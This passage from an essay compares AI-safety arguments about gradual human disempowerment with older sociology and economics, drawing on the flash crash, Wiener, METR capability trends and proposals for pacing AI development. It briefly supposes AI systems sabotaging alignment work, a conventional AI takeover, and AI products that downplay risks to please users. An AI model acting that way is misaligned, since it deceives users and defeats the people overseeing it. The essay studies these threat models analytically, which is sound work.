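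Another participant thought the harm from foolish users might be limited, because people who ignored their advisers would lose influence while those who listened kept theirs. If only 1% of people listened, humanity's influence might fall to a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been, but it would not vanish. Byrnes replied that this argument doesn't work for problems that nearly everyone has to solve together. If half of the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate a treaty against cutting corners on oversight and the other half refuse, the race continues.

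### Krueger's two groups

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, used a simple model to argue that competition could disempower people. Two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, compete, with people in charge of both. Team A's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same, but on condition that they stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but its people will no longer be in power, even though both AI systems do exactly what their users ask.

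He thought real organisations would face the same choice, since one that waited for people to decide could not keep up with one that didn't. Greenblatt replied that B's people could let their AI run everything, as long as they kept the final say over what to do with the gains. He also asked why both teams couldn't survive.

He then changed the model. Two AI companies are evenly matched, but chance puts B anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as A's does, with the small disadvantage of having to keep B's people alive, so B wins nearly half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B might stop for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. B then wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. Its AI is aligned in half of those cases, so B's overall chance of winning with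 an aligned AI is one in six. That is about a third of its chance when alignment is already solved, but far from hopeless. Greenblatt would call the failures ordinary misalignment.

Another participant doubted that keeping people would be cheap. Suppose a company spends $5,000 a month on one human worker and another $5,000 on five AI workers, while its rival spends $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the rival. Greenblatt accepted that people lose their jobs in this example, but answered that it doesn't show the owners losing control. He estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of GDP today, and expected that share to fall as AI enlarged the economy.

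Greenblatt thought the underlying disagreement was about whether a group has to spend resources on alignment once or continually. Krueger expects the spending to continue, partly because people would need strong evidence before they could reasonably trust even a perfectly aligned system, and gathering that evidence takes substantial resources. Competitors who skip the checks will move faster. Groups will also be tempted by new systems that might not be aligned. An honest AI might tell its user that it can build a successor that would win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and ask whether the user wants it. A company that takes this bet seven times has about a 48% chance of still having an aligned system.

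The difference between a single cost and a continuing one is easy to calculate. Suppose that A and B start with equal power and that staying in charge slows B down in one of three ways:

| Cost to B of staying in charge | B's share of their combined power after 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half its power, once | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A tenth of its power relative to A, every year | 37% | 26% | 0.5% |
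| A tenth in the first year, then half the previous year's rate each year | 45% | 45% | 45% |

After about seven years, a modest yearly loss has done more damage than a large single one. But a loss that continues forever can still be harmless if it shrinks fast enough, so Krueger could be wrong about the result even if B's losses never stop.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect the cost to shrink. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and during that time companies would have millions of AI systems working on alignment and thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. If those systems were aligned enough to help, they would probably improve their own alignment and then help more. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be a conventional AI takeover. So the moderate misalignment that gradual disempowerment seems to depend on might not last.

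The critique then tries to make the most convincing case against itself. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are competing, and many people come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend some resources on their own projects. These people stop caring what happens in twenty years and choose AI products that play down the risk. A sensible minority keeps asking for the truth, but it deploys less AI and starts fewer companies, so its share of the world keeps falling. The minority's disadvantage comes from what other people want to hear, and better alignment research would do little to reduce it.

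### Structure and agency

Sociologists have long argued about structure and agency, that is, how far social arrangements determine what people do and how far people can change the arrangements. Marx wrote in 1852 that men make their own history, but not in circumstances they have chosen.

The closest precedent for the exchange about AI advisers is an argument between two Marxists in *New Left Review* in 1969 and 1970. Ralph Miliband had shown that the people who ran capitalist states came largely from the same class as business owners. Nicos Poulantzas replied that their background was not the main point, because the state's place in a capitalist economy would lead other officials to act in much the same way. Miliband thought Poulantzas's account left officials with almost no freedom. Critch's production web works much as Poulantzas thought the state did, since replacing the people changes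 little. Christiano and Greenblatt, like Miliband, want to know who makes the decisions and why that person wouldn't make different ones.

The American sociologist Fred Block described how the pressure works in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977). Governments need business to invest, because when investment falls, jobs and tax revenue fall too, and voters turn against the government. Ministers therefore protect business confidence even if no capitalist has told them to. Critch wants researchers to look for feedback of this kind, which keeps a process going in the same direction whoever is in office. Block had worked out an example for the state more than forty years earlier.

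Critch acknowledges part of the connection. He says he had recently learned that sociologists use the word "field" for a social space in which surrounding structure explains people's behaviour better than freedom or chance. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea of agent-agnostic processes, related it to the proper relationship between markets and states. Critch also declines to choose between structure and agents. He compares the two views to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. Anthony Giddens had made the stronger claim in the 1980s that people continually reproduce social structure by acting within it. The safety researchers therefore repeat a good deal of older sociology about structure.

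The idea of a loyal AI adviser is newer. Merton's 1936 essay on unintended consequences gave several reasons why people fail to foresee the results of what they do. Two were ignorance and error, which a truthful and highly capable AI could greatly reduce. Another was the "imperious immediacy of interest", his term for wanting the first result so badly that one ignores the later ones. Better information does not solve that, and Critch's board members have a worse problem, because they would gladly slow down if the other boards did.

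Social theorists could seldom separate the effects of ignorance from those of competition, since real leaders usually lacked information and faced competitive pressure at the same time. A good AI adviser would supply the information but would not make rivals agree. If institutions still drifted away from the people in charge of them, Poulantzas would have been closer to the truth than Miliband. If the drift stopped, that would suggest ignorance explains more of it than structural theories allowed. The idea of loyal AI advisers is the least familiar part of the argument, and it mostly helps the critics of gradual disempowerment, because such advisers would give people at the top a means of keeping control that no earlier ruling class had.

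## The reply that AI moves faster than institutions can respond

Safety researchers argue that AI may leave voters, courts and regulators no time to act on good advice. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI may develop and spread much faster than regulators can adapt, and that AI workers will make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to oversee. They also think that faster cultural change would leave people less time to build defences against harmful ideas.

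The process is called "gradual" to contrast it with a sudden seizure of power. A change that takes fifteen years is slow compared with a coup, but it may still be too fast for a legislature that needs several years to pass each law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. By then about 200 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which did not exist when the Commission wrote its draft.

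### Three speeds and a ratio

"Fast" can mean that AI systems act quickly, that they improve quickly, or that society adopts them quickly. A technology can be fast in one of these ways and slow in another. Pocket calculators act almost instantly but have barely improved in decades. In the 1890s, electric motors were improving quickly, but most factories kept their steam engines.

How dangerous any of these speeds is depends on how long people take to respond. Suppose, for example, that the number of decisions a society leaves to AI doubles every *D* years, and that people take *L* years to notice a mistake, agree on a remedy and carry it out. By the time they have corrected the mistake, the number of decisions left to AI has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

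| Doubling time | Growth before a one-year correction | Before a four-year correction | Before a ten-year correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.04 times | 1.15 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 4,096 times | about a billion times |

The growth before institutions respond depends only on the ratio of *L* to *D*. If the doubling time fell from twenty years to one, and institutions cut their response time from four years to about ten weeks, the technology would still grow 1.15-fold before they responded. Even a technology that doubles every twenty years grows fourfold if institutions take forty years to respond.

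The formula can't be trusted over many doublings, as the billion in the last row shows. Nothing doubles forever, and a share of the economy can't exceed 100%. Harm may also grow faster or more slowly than whatever is doubling. The formula is useful mainly because people who apply it have to state which speed they mean and how long they think correction takes.

Correction can be quick when one organisation controls the product, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But nobody can withdraw a belief or habit that has spread among millions of people. The claim about culture is therefore plausible, although Kulveit and colleagues would need some measure of how fast people build such defences to quantify it.

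### The flash crash of 2010

In automated trading, machines have already acted faster than people could respond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in about five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Official investigators traced the start of the fall to an investment firm's program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster.

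The contract's price began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, rather than a person, halted trading in it for five seconds. Regulators had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but these required a fall of 10% and were not triggered. Five weeks after the fall, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a new circuit breaker, a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's shares that moved by 10% within five minutes.

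Circuit breakers have had a mixed record since then. Market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the markets reopened in reasonable order. On 24 August 2015, breakers for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 halts, which left traders struggling to value many funds.

Some events end before a pause could help. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden moves in American share prices from 2006 to 2011, or more than ten per trading day. In each, the price moved more than 0.8% in one direction, through at least ten consecutive changes, in less than a second and a half. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Crashes shorter than roughly that were much more common and their sizes followed a different pattern, which Johnson and colleagues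 interpret as a shift to a market where only machines set prices.

They explain the shift by crowding. On their theory, speed does harm partly by making traders behave alike. A program that has to act in milliseconds must be simple, so it can use only a short stretch of past prices. In their model, a program that looks at the last *m* price moves has 2^(*m*+1) strategies to choose from. With *m* = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, and 500 traders will mostly do different things. With *m* = 3 there are only 16, so on average about 31 traders share each strategy, and the price jumps when they all act together.

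The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The ten shares with the most such events all belonged to financial institutions, and Johnson and colleagues suspect a link with the banking crisis. But bank shares were unusually volatile in those years anyway. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares several years of the US market and finds that liquidity, or how easily people can trade without moving the price, plays a dominant role in such events. If so, low liquidity may matter as much as trading speed.

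The trading case is encouraging because it shows that people can control machines much faster than themselves if they decide in advance when another machine should stop them. But falling prices give an immediate and unmistakable warning, and a five-minute pause does little harm. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much influence people have over their government, and a country that ran its hospitals on AI could not simply switch it off while people decided what to do. The new rules also dealt only with crashes. Machines had taken over high-speed trading, and nobody gave that work back to people.

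### Cultural lag and social acceleration

Sociologists have described this ratio in words for about a century. William Ogburn, who co-wrote the 1922 list of multiple discoveries that Merton used, published *Social Change* in the same year. In it he argued that tools and machines usually change first, and that laws, customs and institutions adjust only after a "cultural lag". His best-known example was industrial accidents. American factories filled with dangerous machinery in the later nineteenth century, but most states did not make employers compensate injured workers until after 1910. Ogburn also expected inventions to come faster and faster, because each gives inventors more to combine, and this would make the ratio worse.

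Later writers mostly explained why the response is slow. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler described the distress of people who face too much change in too short a time. He thought people can adapt only so fast, which would put a lower limit on *L* however well they organised themselves.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that even a fast-moving government would face. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is expensive and slow. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and by the time the United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, engines and refineries depended on it. The dilemma applies directly to gradual disempowerment, where the dependence of firms and ministries on AI would itself be the harm.

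Speed also changes which institution makes corrections. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman observed that constitutions give slow deliberation to legislatures and quick action to the executive. When events speed up, presidents and ministers gain power because parliaments cannot keep pace. So keeping *L* short might make a society less democratic.

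The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa wrote in *Social Acceleration* (2005) that democratic decisions may be getting slower while everything else gets faster, because people with less in common need longer to agree. He described technology, social change and the pace of daily life as speeding one another up. Busy people buy machines to save time, the machines change how everyone works, and people have to hurry to keep up.

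### How much of the argument Wiener had

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came closest to the safety researchers' version. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to be useful. He concluded that the slowness of human action may "nullify" our control of machines, and that our understanding has to develop "pari passu", or in step, with their performance. His argument uses the same ratio and adds that only relative speed matters.

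Wiener also saw that a working off switch is not enough, because people who cannot keep up with a machine's data may not know until too late that they should turn it off. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

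Something similar happened to the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Faulty software sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff could have shut the system down at any time, but they did not know what was wrong, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse.

In a less familiar passage near the end of the article, Wiener thought that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. An individual scientist sees only a small part of the development of science, and so cannot easily judge where it is going. This fits the gradual part of gradual disempowerment, because somebody who spends a career in an economy that is slowly replacing people might be in the same position. The process would be too slow for them to see as a whole, even though each machine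 worked too fast for them to check.

By Merton's standard, Wiener had the whole argument about the speed at which machines act, because he gave the mechanism and its main consequences. He had part of the argument about improvement, since he described programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play. But he said little about adoption. His factory owner makes a mistake that a wiser owner could have avoided, whereas in "Gradual Disempowerment" firms hand decisions to fast machines because slower firms lose. Ogburn and Collingridge supply most of what he left out about institutions. Johnson and colleagues describe the competition, including a company that was laying a new transatlantic cable to save traders five milliseconds.

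A critic who says the theory is old is therefore more clearly right about speed than about any of the other replies. AI could still outpace institutions by a larger ratio than before, but that has to be measured.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes people. It originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. The early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

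This figure seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The ratio depends only on the doubling time.

It is less clear what the doubling means outside software and mathematics. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models lagged where success depended on judgement. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff thought none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical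 arguments. Much of the work of governing also depends on judgement.

Another measure suggests that improvement is speeding up. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5 in the hope that companies would use such figures to pace their work. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. On their logarithmic scale, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

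There are several reasons not to put that seven into the formula. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's own curve and noted the same limitation. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once. Broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's staff tried to explain this mismatch in a note on 5 December, tentatively suggesting that models differ in how much they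 gain from producing longer outputs.

Whether AI is now speeding up its own development matters more for the ratio, because *D* would then keep shrinking while *L* stayed the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

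The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this in a November 2026 comment. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistants for it. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, and finds no acceleration on one of its four measures. A speed-up that each company gets only once would shorten the doubling time but would not keep shortening it.

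Forecasts matter here because a government that trusts them can start work before the harm appears. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of predictions with the results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, almost thirty years before a ministry planning around that date would have been ready.

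"AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that figure to 75%. After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that in 2027 a company would probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

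### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not be very alarmed by this. "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI affects society only when people put it to use, which takes decades. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption. Their argument is meant to hold however fast the methods improve.

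Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains from electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. They gained a lot only when they rearranged whole factories around the production line, and they had to learn by trial and error how to do that and how to hire and train workers for it.

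Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Failures like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious. Similarly, self-driving cars needed more than two decades of improvement because nobody could let them learn from millions of real crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect governments to regulate any new dangers that adoption creates, as they did with circuit breakers after the flash crash.

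Their figures on use are now old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% by the end of 2025, above the 4% that most forecasters had expected. The combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026, five months before superforecasters expected it to reach $90 billion. But Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

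If the 5.7% doubled every two years, it would reach about 23% after four years. If it doubled every year, it would reach about 91%, although growth would surely slow before then. These are shares of work that people do with AI's help, which is very different from work that AI does alone. Adoption so far looks quick by historical standards but still rather shallow.

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people do not always wait for their institutions to act. In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", argued that doctors and lawyers had begun consulting chatbots long before hospitals or courts approved them. People can use a chatbot on the computer they already have, whereas adopting electricity required new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this reply by distinguishing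 use from availability. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any change to how the hospital is organised.

A stronger reply is that AI might do the reorganising. Factory owners needed decades because people had to redesign the work, test the new arrangement and teach it to one another. AI systems that could do those things would shorten the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, and that societies limit experiments on people for good reason. METR's results on judgement support their argument for now, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

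Adoption can also be uneven. An AI company can use its newest model on the day it finishes training, without anyone else's approval. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a few companies could need far fewer people while most other organizations were still deciding which software to buy. Average adoption would then be a poor measure of who was gaining power.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right, gradual disempowerment could still happen. Slow adoption gives people more time, but Collingridge's dilemma also arises with slow technologies such as cars, which took half a century to become indispensable. Slow adoption would, however, weaken the claim that AI's pace sets it apart from earlier technologies. With a doubling time in decades, AI would be the same kind of case as the factory machinery in Ogburn's book.

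### Institutions that speed up

Institutions could also use AI to respond faster. Tax inspectors could check every return within hours, and a regulator could test a new product against thousands of possible misuses in a morning. If *L* fell by the same proportion as *D*, the ratio would stay the same.

The French theorist Paul Virilio described what people can lose in such a bargain. In *Speed and Politics* (1977) he discussed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The superpowers still had about fifteen minutes' warning of a nuclear attack, but missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the Americans' warning to seconds. Virilio argued that as weapons became faster, political leaders would have no time left to decide anything, and states could keep pace with their enemies only by leaving the decision to automatic systems.

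He was writing about war, but the same problem could arise in ordinary government. Some of the time in *L* goes to clerical work, such as drafting a rule or counting replies, which AI can speed up without much loss. The rest is the time people need to hear about a proposal, argue over it and change their minds. A government that gives the public sixty days to comment on a planned law could have AI read every reply overnight. It could also cut the sixty days to six hours, but then few people would have time to reply, though other AI systems still could.

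## Whether the practical recommendations differ from those of earlier social theory

Much of what AI safety researchers recommend is old, like giving the public time to comment on a planned law, which is a long-standing remedy for governments that stop responding to citizens. If these researchers understand more than earlier social theorists did, their recommendations ought to differ.

### What AI researchers recommend

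Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI gains, strengthening people's influence directly, and aligning whole systems. The limits include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for people to stay involved in important industries. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable that is, the more a company or country gains by evading the limit. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and research that people can still understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. On aligning whole systems, they mainly call for research, and they think nobody has a convincing picture of how very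 capable AI could fit into society while people keep real influence.

Drago and Laine (2025) make more specific recommendations in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of oil states. They argue that once AI does the work, powerful people lose their incentive to invest in everyone else. Their remedy is to avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means building defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, so that no government can use a catastrophe to justify confining AI to one national project. Diffusing means making tools that extend people's abilities instead of agents that replace them, and later giving each person an AI agent that earns money for them. Democratising includes campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and perhaps a public fund that owns shares in automated companies.

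Drago and Laine admit that extending people's abilities is only a temporary measure. In 2025 they calculated from METR's trend that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. METR's more recent doubling time is half as long, which would cut the seven years to about three and a half.

Other proposals aim to slow AI itself. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers one of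 the reasons so many people could sign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, soon went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreed limits among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. That was in September. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at the frontier, while still rejecting a pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five parts:

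- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- The government, or testers it licensed, could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of employees.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Past certain thresholds of ability, they could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had kept up.

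### What Meade, Illich, Winner and Wiener recommended

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, the British economist James Meade (1964) called his subject strangely neglected and increasingly important as automation developed. He argued that wages guide how much labour employers use and are also most people's income. If machines make labour less valuable, a wage low enough to keep everybody employed may be too low to live on, and most of what the economy produces goes to whoever owns the machines. Meade pictured a few immensely rich owners employing much of the population as butlers and kitchen maids, and called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise".

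Meade considered four responses, which Stuart White discusses in openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*. Trade unions could force wages up, though employers would then hire fewer people. A welfare state could tax the rich and pay the poor. A property-owning democracy would spread capital so widely that everyone drew an income from it, and a socialist state would own the capital and pay each citizen an equal dividend. Meade wanted to combine the last two. In the chapter *Property-owning democracy*, he wrote almost rapturously about the culture that might follow if automation shrank everyone's earnings but all citizens owned property.

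Meade had two objections to relying on income tax, in a passage that *Meade on property* (2018) reproduces. The rates would have to be so steep that people would work, save and innovate less. The tax would also equalise incomes without directly equalising property, which he valued because it made its owners independent of employers and the authorities. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens who live on state payments would lack this independence. Meade saw the problem sixty years earlier and had an answer, although it depends on governments continuing to protect the property of people they don't need.

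Anthropic's recommendations in June 2026 were close to his. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the company's economic proposals included capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger safety net.

Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest turned social critic, wanted to limit the tools themselves. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he argued that a technology or institution helps people up to a point, beyond which it makes them dependent. A city built around cars, for example, leaves people no practical way to live without one. He called this a "radical monopoly" and thought communities should set upper limits by political decision. He approved of "convivial" tools, which anybody could use as much or as little as they liked, for their own purposes.

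Langdon Winner ended *Autonomous Technology* with advice on choosing technologies. He preferred those that non-experts could understand and change, and those that created less dependence. He also proposed "epistemological Luddism", in which people unplug a system for a while to learn how they have come to depend on it.

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to warn him that machines would soon replace factory workers' judgement as well as their muscles. Wiener had declined to advise a company on this. He suggested that the union could get hold of the new machines first and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea, and he offered to support either course. Reuther was interested and they met the next year, but nothing lasting came of it. In 1950 the union signed a five-year contract with General Motors that brought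 rising pay and pensions and left decisions about machinery to the managers.

### The two sets of advice compared

In this table, "same" means that someone could carry out the recommendation by following the older version with little change. "Adapted" means that the idea is old but its object or method has changed. "New" means that the mechanism has no real predecessor.

| Recommendation about AI | Closest earlier version | Verdict | Reason |
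|---|---|---|---|
| Share AI profits through taxes, capital accounts or a public fund | Meade's wider ownership and equal dividend | Same | Meade designed them for an automated economy |
| Put outside evaluators inside companies | Factory inspectors and bank supervisors | Same | Amodei himself cites banking |
| Align whole systems | Political economy and cybernetics | Same so far | Kulveit and colleagues ask for research and offer no specific remedy |
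| Build tools that extend people's abilities | Illich's convivial tools | Adapted | Illich wanted to cap powerful tools, Drago and Laine to keep people competitive |
| Improve democratic procedures | Choosing citizens by lot | Adapted | AI can summarise and mediate among far more people |
| Measure people's influence | Winner's test of dependence | Adapted | Winner gave a criterion but no numbers |
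| Wait before a model helps build its successor | Illich's speed limit for vehicles | Adapted | The limit applies to a rate of improvement |
| Control computing power | The 1946 plan to control uranium | Adapted | The amount needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Bar AI from owning assets | Medieval limits on Church land | Adapted | The owner would be a machine that can also manage what it owns |
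| Give each person an AI delegate | Lawyers and union officials | Adapted | Everyone could afford one, and it could work all day |
| Decide what AI systems must refuse | A soldier's duty to refuse criminal orders | New | A manufacturer builds in the refusal beforehand |
| Act while institutions still need people | Wiener's letter and the dockers' agreement of 1960 | Adapted | The deadline applies to everyone and not to one trade |

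One advantage of an old remedy is that someone may already have tried it. Meade begged his readers not to object "It can't be done", because Sweden already taxed capital gains, wealth, gifts and bequests. But Sweden abolished its taxes on gifts and inheritance at the end of 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007. In Britain, the Thatcher government promised a property-owning democracy and sold shares in state companies to the public. Millions of people bought some, but the proportion of the stock market owned by individuals kept falling, from over half in the early 1960s to about an eighth by the 2010s. *Owning the Future*, from Common Wealth, a think tank that campaigns for public ownership, calls the promise "illusory", and the figures support that description, at least for shares.

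Bank supervisors have a mixed record too. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had found many problems but had not made the bank fix them. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this weakness, because testers could block a training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

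### Delegates, owners and refusals

The public defender is a good precedent for the AI delegate. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled that states must provide a lawyer for anyone accused of a serious crime who couldn't pay for one, partly because the state had its own lawyers. Amodei's case for a right to use AI when dealing with the state, described by Ojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, follows the same reasoning. But many public defenders have far more cases than they can prepare properly, because the legislatures that pay for them gain little by paying more. Cheap AI would ease that problem but not remove it, since the other side could buy better AI.

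Unlike a lawyer, Drago and Laine's version of the agent also earns its user an income by drawing on that person's taste and local knowledge, and the state would tax the user instead of the agent. Having such an agent is closer to owning a machine, and IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* had already suggested that workers should own part of the robots that replace them. The user stays economically useful only as long as their judgement adds something to the agent's.

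AI might also help people deliberate together. Google DeepMind researchers published an experiment in *Science* in 2024 in which an AI system read the opinions of small groups in Britain and drafted statements that their members could agree on. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* criticises Drago and Laine for overlooking a method that needs no AI, the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot. In 2017 Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he dropped or weakened many of the 149 it made. In both countries, the assembly's influence depended on what politicians did with its advice.

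Drago and Laine would forbid AI systems to own assets or shares, sit on boards or serve as senior executives. They concede that this sounds silly at present, but want the principle in law before companies are tempted to allow any of this. Edward I of England imposed a similar rule on the Church in 1279, when he banned gifts of land to it without his permission. Lords collected dues when a landowner died or left an heir under age, so they lost this income when land passed to a monastery, which never died. Donors soon avoided the ban by giving land to individuals who held it for a monastery's benefit, and Parliament did not extend the ban to such gifts until 1391.

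American states once barred companies from owning shares in other companies because they feared how large companies might grow. Around 1890 New Jersey dropped its restriction, companies moved there, and other states relaxed theirs to compete. Kulveit and colleagues predict that the same will happen to limits on AI that only some countries adopt. Idaho and Utah already refuse to recognise AI as a legal person. But a ban on ownership by AI would do little to stop the easiest evasion, which has a medieval precedent and uses a human owner on paper who approves whatever the AI suggests.

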